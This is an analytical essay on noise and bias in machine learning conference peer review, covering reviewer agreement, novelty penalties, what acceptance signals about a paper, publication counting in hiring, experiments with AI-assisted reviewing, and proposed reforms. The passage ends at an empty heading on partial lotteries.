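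The trial tested policies on model use, and many reviewers ignored them. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy had used one for something forbidden. Among randomized reviewers, a detector classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. If the survey's figures for the difference in use are accurate, the trial would probably have detected an effect of model use on scores of more than about 0.1 points. If the detector's smaller difference is closer to the truth, the trial could have missed an effect of half a point.

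Despite the near-zero effect on decisions, models could also have changed which papers ICML accepted, by leading reviewers to favor different ones without changing the acceptance rate or average score. Kim and colleagues did not have two committees judge each paper under each policy, so the trial can't show whether models made decisions more consistent or better.

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote one clearly labeled review for each of 22,977 papers, for less than $1 per paper. The reviews gave no score and replaced no human reviewer. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews were more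 likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain errors themselves.

Among committee members who answered the survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Every paper got an AI review, so Biswas and colleagues had no comparison group to show whether the reviews affected decisions. Respondents may also have been more enthusiastic than those who didn't answer.

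Language models may help most with finding errors, since human reviewers are weak at it. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, rare in the field, that tested reviewers at a major machine learning conference with a planted error. Only one of 79 human reviews caught it, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws.

In an experiment NeurIPS designed for 2026, volunteer reviewers are randomly assigned, for each paper, to use no model, a model with little guidance, or a model with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. No results seem to be out yet. The experiment should show which kind of help produces reviews that area chairs prefer, but finding out whether the conference chose better papers would take a second committee or a later follow-up.

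## Why strong papers are harder to recognise

Base rates and range restriction explain much of the apparent gap between how well reviewers reject bad papers and how well they pick good ones, but they don't explain a few findings. Reviewers at one of Cicchetti's journals agreed more on outright rejection than on the top ratings. Grant reviewers agreed very little about the best 70% of applications. At NeurIPS, a second committee was hardly more likely to accept papers the first had chosen for spotlights than those it had chosen as ordinary posters. ICLR's ratings show a much smaller gap between strong and weak papers, so the remaining asymmetry is probably modest.

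### Checking faults and guessing importance

A reviewer can find a false step in a proof by reading it, but whether other researchers will build on the result depends on events that haven't happened yet. According to one reply printed with Cicchetti's review, scientists can probably judge importance reliably only years after publication. Faults are also easier to prove to other people. A reviewer can show the rest of the committee that a theorem is wrong, but has no comparable evidence that an idea will matter.

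If this were the main reason for the asymmetry, reviewers should agree more about a paper's methods than its importance. In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012), the philosopher Carole Lee collected estimates of how reliable a single reviewer's marks are on separate criteria.

| Reviewers for | Importance or originality | Methods or design |
|---|---|---|
| *Educational Psychology* | 0.12 | 0.23 |
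| *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Australian Research Council grants | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The average is 0.19 in both columns, so these studies give no sign that reviewers judge faults more consistently than importance. There are only three studies, however, and all are old and from outside machine learning. Reviewers also often miss checkable faults, as when medical reviewers found only about three in ten of the major errors that researchers had planted.

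Most rejections don't seem to depend on a provable fault either. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees disagreed on 203 papers, and the chairs rejected only four of these because of a fatal flaw. At ICLR, where reviewers also score separate qualities, Kargaran and colleagues found that the overall rating correlated most strongly with the score for contribution, then with the score for soundness. A low rating therefore probably reflects an opinion about how much a paper adds at least as often as it reflects a mistake in the paper.

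### Several judgments in one number

Lee argues that two reviewers can disagree without either being wrong. Lee draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who observed that scientists may all value accuracy and still differ about which theory is more accurate, because they care about different phenomena. Reviewers may likewise agree that novelty matters but disagree about whether a paper is novel. Lee cites a study of more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts, in which two reviewers of the same manuscript rarely made the same criticisms or contradicted each other. They mostly wrote about different parts of the work. Editors sometimes encourage this by choosing one reviewer for theory and another for statistics.

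Lee suggests in a footnote that this might explain why reviewers agree more on rejection. Some manuscripts may be neither significant, sound nor novel, so reviewers reject them whichever quality they focus on. But every reviewer should also favour a paper that is strong in every respect. The suggestion therefore explains the difference only if papers that are weak all round are more common than papers that are strong all round. That seems likely, though nobody has measured it.

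Reviewers also have to combine their opinions on separate criteria into one score. In *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, Lee (2015) calls it commensuration bias when they weight the criteria in a way that works against the goals of science. Her main example is an analysis of 32,546 NIH applications. A one-point change in a proposal's mark for approach, meaning its methods, went with a 6.7-point change in its overall score, presumably on the NIH's final scale of 10 to 90. A one-point change in the mark for innovation went with a change of only 1.4 points. A very original proposal with a weak method would therefore do badly. In *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, Heesen (2022) used social choice theory, the study of how to combine several rankings into one, to argue that grant reviewers often cannot avoid this bias.

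Different weights can explain only some of the disagreement. Suppose that every reviewer perceives a paper's soundness and importance perfectly, that the two are unrelated and that each has a variance of 1. One reviewer gives soundness 80% of the weight, and another gives importance 80%. The correlation between their scores is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.47.$$

If sounder papers also tend to be more important, with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between reviews rises to 0.79. Two first-round reviews at ICLR now have a correlation of about 0.2, so reviewers must also disagree about each criterion, as Lee's figures suggest. In the example, the correlation is the same for strong papers as for weak ones, so differences in weighting lower agreement in general but don't by themselves make good papers harder to recognise than bad ones.

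### Few papers at the top

Influential papers are rare, and clear accepts have become rarer at ICLR. Suppose that review scores and log citations have a correlation of 0.30 and that a conference accepts the top quarter of papers by score. It would reject about 94% of the papers in the bottom 1% by citations but accept only about 55% of those in the top 1%, even though its reviewers would be equally good at judging both groups.

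Mistakes about strong papers are also more noticeable. On the logarithmic scale that researchers use for citations, expecting 9 citations for a paper that gets 99 is as large an error as expecting 99 for one that gets 999, but people remember the second error.

*ReviewGuard* (2026), which trained a language model to write reviews that track later citations, lists some papers of this kind. MMBench, a test for AI models that interpret images, received an average reviewer score of 5.25 and later collected 1,618 citations. CogVLM, a model that handles images and text, averaged 5.75 and collected 697. Both scores are close to the usual acceptance line, so the reviewers thought these papers were middling rather than bad. Searching thousands of rejected papers for the most cited will turn up a few like these, and *ReviewGuard* cautions that they don't prove the reviews were wrong.

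Reviewers recognize some influential papers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) looked at 126 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, of which 13 were in the top tenth by citations. The ten papers that human reviewers scored highest included five of those 13 and left out eight. Ten papers picked at random would include about one of the 13 on average, and five or more only about once in a thousand tries. High scores also help a paper get accepted and noticed, so the scores may have led to some of the citations.

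### One bad review

If committees want every reviewer to approve, a single critic can get a paper rejected, and committees would favor papers that nobody dislikes over papers that some people love. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found signs of this at ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Among papers with an average score above 6, reviewers disagreed more about the rejected ones, which suggests that one harsh review can outweigh several good ones. But among papers averaging below 5, reviewers disagreed more about the accepted ones, so a strong supporter can sometimes get a low-scoring paper accepted. An area chair may also be right to side with a lone critic, who may have found a real error.

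In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested how critics influence other reviewers, using experiments in two grant competitions at a US medical school with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. Reviewers scored each proposal alone, then saw scores from other reviewers and could change their own. The experimenters controlled whether those other scores were higher or lower. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Their written comments showed that lower scores also led them to look for more weaknesses. Lane and colleagues concluded that when reviewers see one another's scores, safe proposals with few faults may beat bolder ones whose strengths outweigh their faults.

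In ICLR's discussions, by contrast, reviewers mostly raise low scores toward those of their colleagues. The difference may arise because authors can answer criticism at ICLR but could not in the grant experiments.

If lone critics often sank excellent papers, rejected papers with divided reviews should be better than their average scores suggest. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested something close to this. Some research funders give each reviewer a "golden ticket" to approve a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang ranked 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, by several rules. For each rule, Wang selected the top-ranked papers, equal in number to 10% of the papers ICLR had accepted. The table shows how many percentile points higher these papers ranked by citations than a random selection of rejected papers,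 with 95% intervals.

| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) |
| Highest single score | 5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | 1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| One unusually strong supporter | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) |

Disagreement among reviewers was a poor guide to which rejected papers would do well, and the average score was better. Wang also compared 698 pairs of rejected papers that had the same average score and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer whose score was high enough for acceptance. Those papers ranked an average of 0.17 points higher by citations, a difference well within chance.

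This is fairly strong evidence that lone critics are not the main reason ICLR misses good papers. But Wang could trace citations for only 70% of the rejected papers. Wang also measured average citations, so a few brilliant papers among those that divided reviewers would hardly show. And many of the scores date from after the discussion, when some reviewers had changed their minds.

### Do reviewers mark down novelty?

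Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues report the best-known experiment on novelty in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They worked with a US medical school on a competition that attracted 150 short research proposals about diseases of the hormone system. Each of 142 medical researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, producing 2,130 scores. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

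Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical research. A librarian chose the keywords from a standard medical list. After adjusting for topic, the applicant's publication record and features such as the number of references, they found that the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, or about one standard deviation of the scores. Almost all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, and scores rose with novelty among the least novel ones.

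The size of the penalty is uncertain. Boudreau and colleagues randomized who read each proposal but could not randomize its novelty, so their estimate depends on adjustments for other differences between proposals. It uses 689 scores of only 72 proposals, all from applicants at the host university. Without the adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers argue that the adjustments uncover an effect that the other differences had hidden. That may be right, but making so many adjustments with so few proposals leaves the estimate fragile. In an earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) reported that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. They also could not rule out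 that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

The experiment's other result is more reliable because reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals. Reviewers who had published on hormone diseases scored proposals 0.37 points lower than those who had not. Reviewers whose work was furthest from a proposal scored it about one point higher than those whose work was closest. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more problems. If so, the reviewers best able to recognise a strong paper also judge its faults most harshly.

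The largest study of finished papers, *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022), found that journals favoured novel work. It examined 20,538 submissions to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 to 47 physics journals, and counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that researchers rarely cite together. The journals accepted 32% of the papers overall, and the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. Reviewers were about equally favourable to both groups and disagreed about them equally often. Much of the preference came from editors. At *Cell*, editors were 18.1 percentage points more likely to accept the most novel papers than the least novel when reviewers were equally enthusiastic.

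About half of the papers that *Cell* rejected are missing from that study, because Teplitskiy and colleagues needed a published version to measure novelty. If journals rejected many novel papers that never appeared anywhere, the study would overstate the preference for novelty. The journals also favored papers with mostly conventional references, by 19.9 points between the most and least conventional fifths. The papers that did best combined a few unusual references with otherwise conventional ones.

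Both results could be right. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which reviewers like surprising ideas. An idea can surprise reviewers only if they doubted it beforehand, and a finished paper has results to overcome that doubt, while a grant proposal does not. Reviewers might therefore reject a surprising proposal and later welcome the paper that came out of it.

Conference papers are finished work, so the journal result is probably the better guide to them. The limited evidence from machine learning shows neither a penalty nor a reward. ICLR's accepted and rejected papers were almost equally disruptive, meaning they changed the direction of later research to a similar degree. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* also found that 280 papers ICLR had rejected and then accepted in a later year had a median disruptiveness of 0.758, compared with 0.759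 for papers it had never rejected. Disruptiveness isn't the same as novelty, though.

### Is there one merit to detect?

All these explanations assume that some papers are better than others and that reviewers fail to notice. A survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors casts some doubt on the first assumption. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked everyone who had submitted more than one paper to rank their submissions by scientific contribution (*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, 2022). The survey opened four days after the deadline, before anyone had seen reviews, and the researchers received about 36% of the rankings they requested.

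When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time, compared with 50% for random rankings. In the bell-curve model that fits that year's split decisions, a second committee's scores would reverse the order of an accepted and a rejected paper a little over a fifth of the time. Authors disagreed with the committee more often than a second committee would have, though one author's papers may be closer in quality than two random submissions.

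Co-authors did not agree much better. Two co-authors who ranked the same pair of joint papers put them in opposite orders 32% of the time. If opinions follow a bell curve, two judges with a correlation of $\rho$ order a pair of papers differently a fraction $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the time, so 32% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54. Although co-authors know the work far better than any reviewer, this is close to the 0.575 between the average scores of two whole committees at the same conference. It is about twice the 0.27 between two single first-round reviews at ICLR 2023.

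Rastogi and colleagues concluded that ranking papers objectively may be impossible, and they questioned models that assume each paper has a true quality. But there may also be other reasons why co-authors disagree about which of their papers is better. For example, a student may rank a paper they led above one they only helped with. Authors also overestimated their chances of acceptance, with a median estimate of 70% at a conference that accepted 25.8% of submissions.

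Other evidence suggests that there is some common quality for authors and reviewers to detect. Su and colleagues found that the papers ICML 2023 authors ranked highest among their own later got about twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest. If these rankings reflected only personal taste, they wouldn't predict what thousands of other researchers chose to cite. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the same rankings to test the Isotonic Mechanism, which changes the review scores of an author's papers as little as needed to match the author's ranking. The adjusted scores were closer than the raw ones to the average a paper could expect from many reviewers. If authors and reviewers valued unrelated things, the adjustment should have made the scores worse.

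Rastogi and colleagues object that the method treats an author's ranking as correct, although a co-author may have ranked the papers differently. *Rejoinder* (2026), a reply to comments on the ICML experiment, points out that authors can sort their papers into a few broad groups without ordering those they think are nearly equal. That would help if co-authors mostly disagree about papers that are nearly equal, but the survey's published figures don't show that they do.

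Reviewers therefore share an idea of merit, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in first-round ICLR scores. The rest could come from carelessness or from a reasonable preference for one kind of merit over another, and the scores don't show how much comes from each. Lee proposes reading the reviews and judging which disagreements are reasonable, but nobody seems to have done this on a large scale.

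### The case for disagreement

The reply to Cicchetti that doubted early judgments of importance still defended peer review. It argued that if experts can't tell which papers will matter, inconsistent decisions do little harm and some randomness may even help. Review still removes the "real bloopers" and gives authors useful advice. An editor with divided reviews should lean toward acceptance, and an author who keeps trying will eventually find a journal for a worthy paper. The reply expressed less hope about grants, because applicants have fewer funders to try and a rejected project may never happen.

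In another reply to Cicchetti, Douglas Eckberg, a sociologist at Winthrop College, also rejected the idea that low agreement among reviewers is a problem for science. But his reasons undercut the argument about bloopers. He said that obviously silly submissions are rare, that decisions seldom depend on whether the findings are true, and that journals could accept nearly everything if truth were the only test. If so, reviewers have few bloopers to remove, and most of their rejections reflect preference.

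The first reply probably fits today's machine learning conferences better. About a quarter of ICLR submissions have average review scores of 4 or less, and some contain placeholder results, so there are many weak papers to reject. Committees reject most of them, but they are much worse at catching errors that don't show on a first reading.

The defense also depends on good papers appearing elsewhere after rejection. Most rejected papers probably do, though often a year or more late. Wang found citation records for 70% of papers rejected by ICLR, and for 86% of those from 2022 or earlier. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* reports a much higher loss, with 71% of ICLR's rejected papers disappearing from the scholarly record. Wang left out withdrawn papers, which may explain part of the difference, and papers often change their titles between submissions, which makes them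 hard to track.

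## How much publication should count

Reviewers share some idea of merit but apply it noisily, so an acceptance or a rejection should change a reader's opinion of a paper by a limited amount. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can estimate that amount. Let $T$ mean that a paper is in the top tenth of submissions and $A$ that the conference accepted it. Then

$$P(T \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(A)}.$$

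Before any decision, $P(T)$ is 10%. The other numbers can come from the simulation in which Arbuzov and colleagues accepted the 32% of ICLR papers with the highest average first-round scores. They defined the top tenth by the opinion that a paper's reviewers share. The simulated conference accepted 87% of top-tenth papers under 2023 conditions and 75% under 2027 conditions. Under 2027 conditions, an accepted paper therefore has a 0.75 × 0.10 / 0.32 = 23% chance of being in the top tenth, and a rejected one has a 0.25 × 0.10 / 0.68 = 4% chance.

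| Chance that a paper is in the top tenth | 2023 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 10% | 10% |
| After acceptance | 27% | 23% |
| After rejection | 2% | 4% |
| After acceptance by a conference that made no mistakes | 31% | 31% |

Acceptance more than doubles the chance that a paper is in the top tenth, yet more than three-quarters of accepted papers are outside it. Reviewers' mistakes explain little of this, because a conference that accepts 32 of every 100 papers has to take at least 22 from outside the top tenth. Even perfect judgment could raise the chance only to 31%. Being slightly stricter wouldn't help much either. When Arbuzov and colleagues accepted 28% of papers instead, the chance for 2027 rose from 23% to 25%.

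Acceptance is better evidence that a paper isn't weak than that it is strong. In the 2027 simulation, 22% of accepted papers were from the bottom half of submissions, which implies that 63% of rejected papers were.

Acceptance is a weaker signal of later influence. If review scores correlate at 0.30 with log citations and a conference accepts the top quarter of papers by score, an accepted paper has about a 17% chance of being in the top tenth by citations, compared with 10% for all submissions and about 8% for rejected papers.

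Readers often already know something about a paper, and then it's easier to work with odds. Under 2027 conditions, the simulated conference accepted 75% of top-tenth papers and 27% of the others, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that a paper is in the top tenth by 0.75 / 0.27, or about 2.8. A rejection multiplies them by about 0.34. A close reader who gave a paper an even chance of being in the top tenth should raise that to 73% if it is accepted and lower it to 26% if it is rejected. This assumes that the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the committee's. If both like the same fashionable subject, the decision should count for less.

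Acceptance can become weaker evidence of merit even if reviewers work as well as before. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) measured several features of reviews at computer science conferences and found no consistent decline in median review quality. In the ICLR simulation, most of the drop between 2023 and 2027 came in the final year, when papers had fewer reviews and reviewers had fewer scores to choose from.

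A list of publications also doesn't show failed attempts. In the bell-curve model that fits the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, a paper accepted on its first attempt has about a 34% chance of being in the top tenth. If authors kept resubmitting unchanged papers to equally selective conferences, about half of all papers would get in within five attempts. These would include nearly all the top-tenth papers, so a paper known only to have been accepted on one of those attempts would have about a 20% chance of being in the top tenth.

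### Orals, spotlights and papers without a venue

An oral or spotlight deserves more weight than a poster, but less than its rarity suggests. NeurIPS committees barely agreed on these honors in 2021, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* fitted a model to that disagreement. In the model, 3.2% of submissions are highlighted as spotlights or orals. The best 0.5% of papers have a 37% chance of being highlighted, the next 2.5% have a 21% chance, and the 7% after that have a 12% chance. About 48% of highlighted papers are therefore in the top tenth, and only 22% are in the top 3%. Among all accepted papers, about 32% are in the top tenth.

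Even these figures may be generous, because in the real experiment the second committee accepted the first committee's highlighted papers hardly more often than its posters. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026), a dataset meant to show how AI innovations come about, nevertheless counts a paper as high-quality if NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR made it an oral or spotlight between 2023 and 2025, which gives 3,819 papers. It defends the criterion as objective and easy to replicate. Anyone can look up the same list, but a second set of committees would have chosen a very different one.

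According to Goldberg, Fanti and Shah's *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the USENIX Security conference allocated its long talks at random among accepted papers in 2025. A long talk there that year therefore gives no evidence of a paper's merit beyond its acceptance.

The lack of a venue shouldn't lower a reader's opinion of a preprint or laboratory report that nobody submitted for review, but readers usually can't tell whether a paper without a venue has been rejected. Suppose a paper starts with a 10% chance of being in the top tenth, and researchers submit half of all similar papers to a conference like ICLR 2027. If the paper has no venue a year later, its chance is about 7%. If researchers submit nine in ten, it is about 5%. Companies often publish technical reports they never intend to submit, and for those the chance should stay close to 10%.

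Withdrawal is a worse sign. Assuming authors decided whether to withdraw based solely on their first scores, Arbuzov and colleagues estimated that only 9% of the papers withdrawn from ICLR 2025 were in the top quarter and 28% were in the top half. By that estimate, about 256 withdrawn papers were still in the top quarter.

A report that has not been rejected may also not have been checked. Readers of an unreviewed report have to rely on its evidence or on the authors' reputation, and many choose reputation. Sankaralingam (2025), in *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review*, argues that attention to papers on arXiv depends on the authors' standing, institution and skill at promoting their work on social media.

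### Counting a researcher's acceptances

Several acceptances are better evidence than one, but it takes many to tell two researchers apart. Suppose one researcher's papers each have a 40% chance of acceptance and another's each have a 25% chance. In the bell-curve model of NeurIPS 2021, papers at about the 78th and 66th percentiles of submissions have those chances. If each researcher submits four papers, the stronger one gets more acceptances only 54% of the time.

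| Submissions by each researcher | Stronger has more acceptances | Equal | Weaker has more acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54% | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 69% | 15% | 17% |
| 20 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 40 | 91% | 3% | 6% |

The stronger researcher would need almost 60 submissions to be ahead 95% of the time. Few people have submitted that many papers when they apply for their first academic job. The calculation also assumes that decisions on different papers are independent. If all of one person's papers are on a subject that reviewers dislike, each extra paper provides less information.

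Counting publications also favors people who submit more. If the weaker researcher submits eight papers and the stronger one submits four, the weaker one has more acceptances 46% of the time and the stronger one has more 29% of the time. A publication list doesn't show how many papers the researcher submitted.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* tested a cruder measure, whether an author has ever had a paper accepted. It simulated authors who differed in ability submitting to three successive conferences, with a correlation of 0.5 between an author's ability and the quality of a paper. After the third, 47% of active authors had at least one acceptance, and their average ability was only about a tenth of a standard deviation above that of the rest. This measure treats one acceptance the same as ten, so counting acceptances would have separated the authors better.

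Judging researchers over short periods makes the problem worse. A researcher who submits two papers a year, each with a 40% chance of acceptance, will have none accepted in 36% of years. A manager who looks only at publications from one of those years would see nothing to reward.

Noise in peer review is less of a problem for senior researchers. Sankaralingam observes that acceptances and rejections cancel out for the head of a laboratory, while rejections can shape a student's career. If every paper has a 30% chance of being accepted, a laboratory that submits 40 will typically have between 9 and 15 accepted. A student who submits three will have none accepted about a third of the time.

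### Who uses acceptances, and how

Written rules for academic jobs usually don't set a required number of papers. The computer science department at Ohio State University (2025) expects new assistant professors to have "a record of high-quality research in the computing field". At least two-thirds of the faculty votes cast must support an appointment. The criterion doesn't specify a number of papers or name any conferences, so each voter can decide whether to read the papers or count them.

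Some universities' rules for granting tenure, a permanent academic post, refer to publication venues. Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* describe conferences as the typical premier venue for computer science, but acknowledge that norms and publication rates vary between subfields. American University's *Computer Science TPR Guidelines Tenure Line March 2023* list acceptance rates, impact factors and prestige ratings as common indicators, but acknowledge that these assess the journal rather than the article.

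One reason to spell this out is that colleagues in other departments expect journal articles. In *Beyond Journals*, Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues (2026) argue that Hungary's national research assessment also favors journals over leading conferences, which gives computer scientists the wrong incentives. They traced Hungarians who had published at highly ranked conferences and found that in applied fields, successful researchers were more likely to continue their careers abroad or in industry. Higher pay could also explain that.

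Evidence about how much publications count in doctoral admission is mostly anecdotal. Dettmers (2018), in a guide to applying for doctoral programs in deep learning, assumed that readers aiming at top programs probably already had at least one publication. tw-apply-info's *[2026 Fall] PhD* (2026), a self-report by one applicant, lists five conference papers as first or joint first author and offers from two European institutions. The applicant also had a medical degree, near-perfect grades and three letters of recommendation, so the report can't show how much the papers mattered.

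Some companies count top-tier papers in performance reviews too. Cortes and Lawrence warned that the count would be especially unreliable over a short review period or for researchers early in their careers.

A researcher's publication record can now also restrict what they send in. Under an ICLR rule for 2027, people without an earlier paper at a major venue can each submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* reports a simulation in which authors who had joined in the latest cycle made up about 29% of all authors but led 76% of the papers that the rule blocked. The blocked papers were about as good as the rest.

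### The case for counting, and the case against

Counting acceptances takes little time. If 200 people apply for a post and each sends five papers, reading them all at two hours each would take 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. Conference reviewers have already done much of that reading. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of ICLR 2027 reviews took 188 working years, assuming three hours per review. Reviewers also know more about the subject than most members of a hiring committee.

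The publication count is better than chance, and it may be fairer than the alternatives. Sankaralingam thinks that if acceptances stopped being scarce, committees would turn to less transparent signals, such as the applicant's university and personal connections. Hiding authors' names gives conferences some protection against this. Lorig cites a controlled experiment at the 2017 WSDM conference, in which reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely to favor famous authors and prestigious institutions. This protection is incomplete because reviewers can often find a preprint online, and well-funded groups can submit more papers.

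The main argument against counting publications is that it treats a noisy decision as a measurement. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that researchers should be very wary of using top-tier publication counts to judge individuals. Editors and publishers of scientific journals made a broader case in 2012 in the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). It recommends that institutions not use journal-based measures such as the impact factor as a substitute for judging individual articles or researchers, and it stresses the content of the work, particularly for people early in their careers. DORA was written with journals in mind, but a conference's acceptance rate has the same flaw because it describes the venue, not the paper.

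Counting publications toward jobs and promotions also gives researchers a reason to split their work into more papers, submit weak ones and keep resubmitting. Reviewers then have more papers to read, which makes their decisions noisier and the count less informative.

Counting publications makes the most sense for a first rough sort of a large pool, or for judging people who have made dozens of submissions, and the least sense for choosing between two junior researchers who differ by one or two papers.

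### Judging soundness apart from importance

A single accept-or-reject decision combines two judgments, whether a paper is correct and whether it matters. The journal TMLR separates them. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers judge whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. Reviewers may not reject a paper because its method isn't novel or because it fails to beat the best previous result. If the evidence falls short of a claim, the authors can add evidence or weaken the claim.

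TMLR marks importance separately, with certifications. A paper's editor can recommend one when proposing to accept the paper, according to TMLR's guide for editors. "Featured" certifications rose from 22 to 33 in a year, according to one of the journal's annual reports, and the journal gives its highest mark, "Outstanding", to only one or two papers a year. A certification is one small group's opinion about importance, so it is probably as noisy as a conference's choice of spotlights, but a paper that doesn't get one is still published.

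The drawback is that a hiring committee can learn little about a paper's importance from its acceptance by TMLR. TMLR (2026) announced in October 2025 that it would join a scheme for presenting journal papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS chose 64 TMLR papers for its 2026 meeting, which gives those papers some of the attention that conference papers get. Asking reviewers to concentrate on soundness doesn't guarantee that papers are sound. Bianchi and colleagues found in their audit that potentially substantive mistakes were more common in TMLR papers than in ICLR or NeurIPS papers, though TMLR papers may simply contain more to check.

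Sankaralingam would go further and have conferences accept every sound paper, then let experts bet on which ones will matter. Each expert would get a limited number of tokens to invest in published papers, and each paper's total would immediately signal its prestige. Three years later, the organizers would compare the bets with how often each paper had been cited and used, and experts who had predicted well would gain influence in later rounds. In Sankaralingam's simulations, this raised the share of high-impact papers identified from 28% to over 85%.

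That result depends on how well the simulated experts could judge papers. With more skilled experts, the share approached 100%. When their skill was low, a simpler market in which they couldn't choose their bets did no better than today's system. Bets may also be self-fulfilling in the test after three years, because a large public bet on a paper would attract readers, who might then cite it.

Lorig proposes replacing journals with an open archive where registered readers would comment and vote on papers. The main difficulty, Lorig acknowledges, is that people rarely comment voluntarily. Only about 7% of the biology and medical preprints posted on two sites in 2020 received a comment within roughly seven months. Votes could also favor famous authors at least as much as reviewers do, and junior researchers might not dare to criticize senior ones under their own names. Lorig suggests that a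 small group of editors could request reviews and that critics could use verified pseudonyms.

### Spending reviewers' time differently

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* proposes giving every paper many quick judgments and only the top-ranked papers full reviews. An AI system would first screen out the fifth of papers that were badly written or contained basic errors. Each remaining paper would have a short summary in a fixed format. One author of every submission would rank sets of ten summaries from best to worst, and twenty people would rank each paper. The top 30% of submissions would then get three full reviews, mainly to check that the papers support the claims in their summaries.

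| Simulated result | Today's process | Staged process |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours per submission | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Papers in the top 3–10% accepted | 74% | 95.5% |
| Papers in the top 0.5% made spotlights or orals | 37% | 97% |
| Accepted papers that a rerun would accept again | 50% | 73% |

Someone reading a publication list would gain less. An accepted paper's chance of being in the top tenth would rise only from 32% to about 39%, because the conference would still accept about a quarter of submissions. The larger benefit would be that the conference rejected hardly any top-tenth papers.

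The proposal assumes that ranking a summary for six minutes is as reliable as writing a full review, but nobody has measured whether it is. In the simulation, the staged process still accepted 85.8% of papers in the top 3–10% when the rankings were three times as noisy. The simulation can't show whether short summaries favor ideas that are easy to explain, or whether authors would mark down their competitors. Papers that didn't reach the final stage would also get no written reviews, a loss for authors who need advice.

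Astronomers already use a similar method. At the ALMA observatory, people applying for telescope time judge the competing proposals, which are short, and each puts ten of them in order. The observatory has handled more than 8,000 proposals this way in five rounds of applications, and the applicants' rankings were about as consistent as the ones expert panels gave before discussion.

Conferences could get part of the gain at the top without a new process. In simulation, if the chairs chose spotlights and orals by reviewers' average scores, the share of top-0.5% papers selected for one would rise from 37% to 66%.

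Accepting more papers would be simpler, and fewer good papers would be resubmitted from one conference to the next. Sankaralingam estimates informally that 40% to 50% of submissions in mature fields such as computer architecture are sound, rigorous and novel, though conferences reject most of them. But if a conference accepted half its submissions, an accepted paper would have at most a 20% chance of being in the top tenth, even with perfect reviewers. The meetings are also nearly full. ICML warned weeks before its 2026 meeting in Seoul that registration was very close to capacity, and NeurIPS 2026 is spread across Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

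A conference can also accept more papers by letting authors fix them. FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, allowed revisions for the first time this year. It accepted 109 of 933 reviewed papers outright and gave the authors of 304 others three and a half weeks to revise. It then accepted 216 of the revised papers, for an overall acceptance rate of 33% of all submissions. The organizers thought many papers had improved a lot. But reviewers had only a little over a week for the second round, some stopped responding, and authors who had made every requested change were upset when the conference still rejected their papers.

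### Partial lotteries

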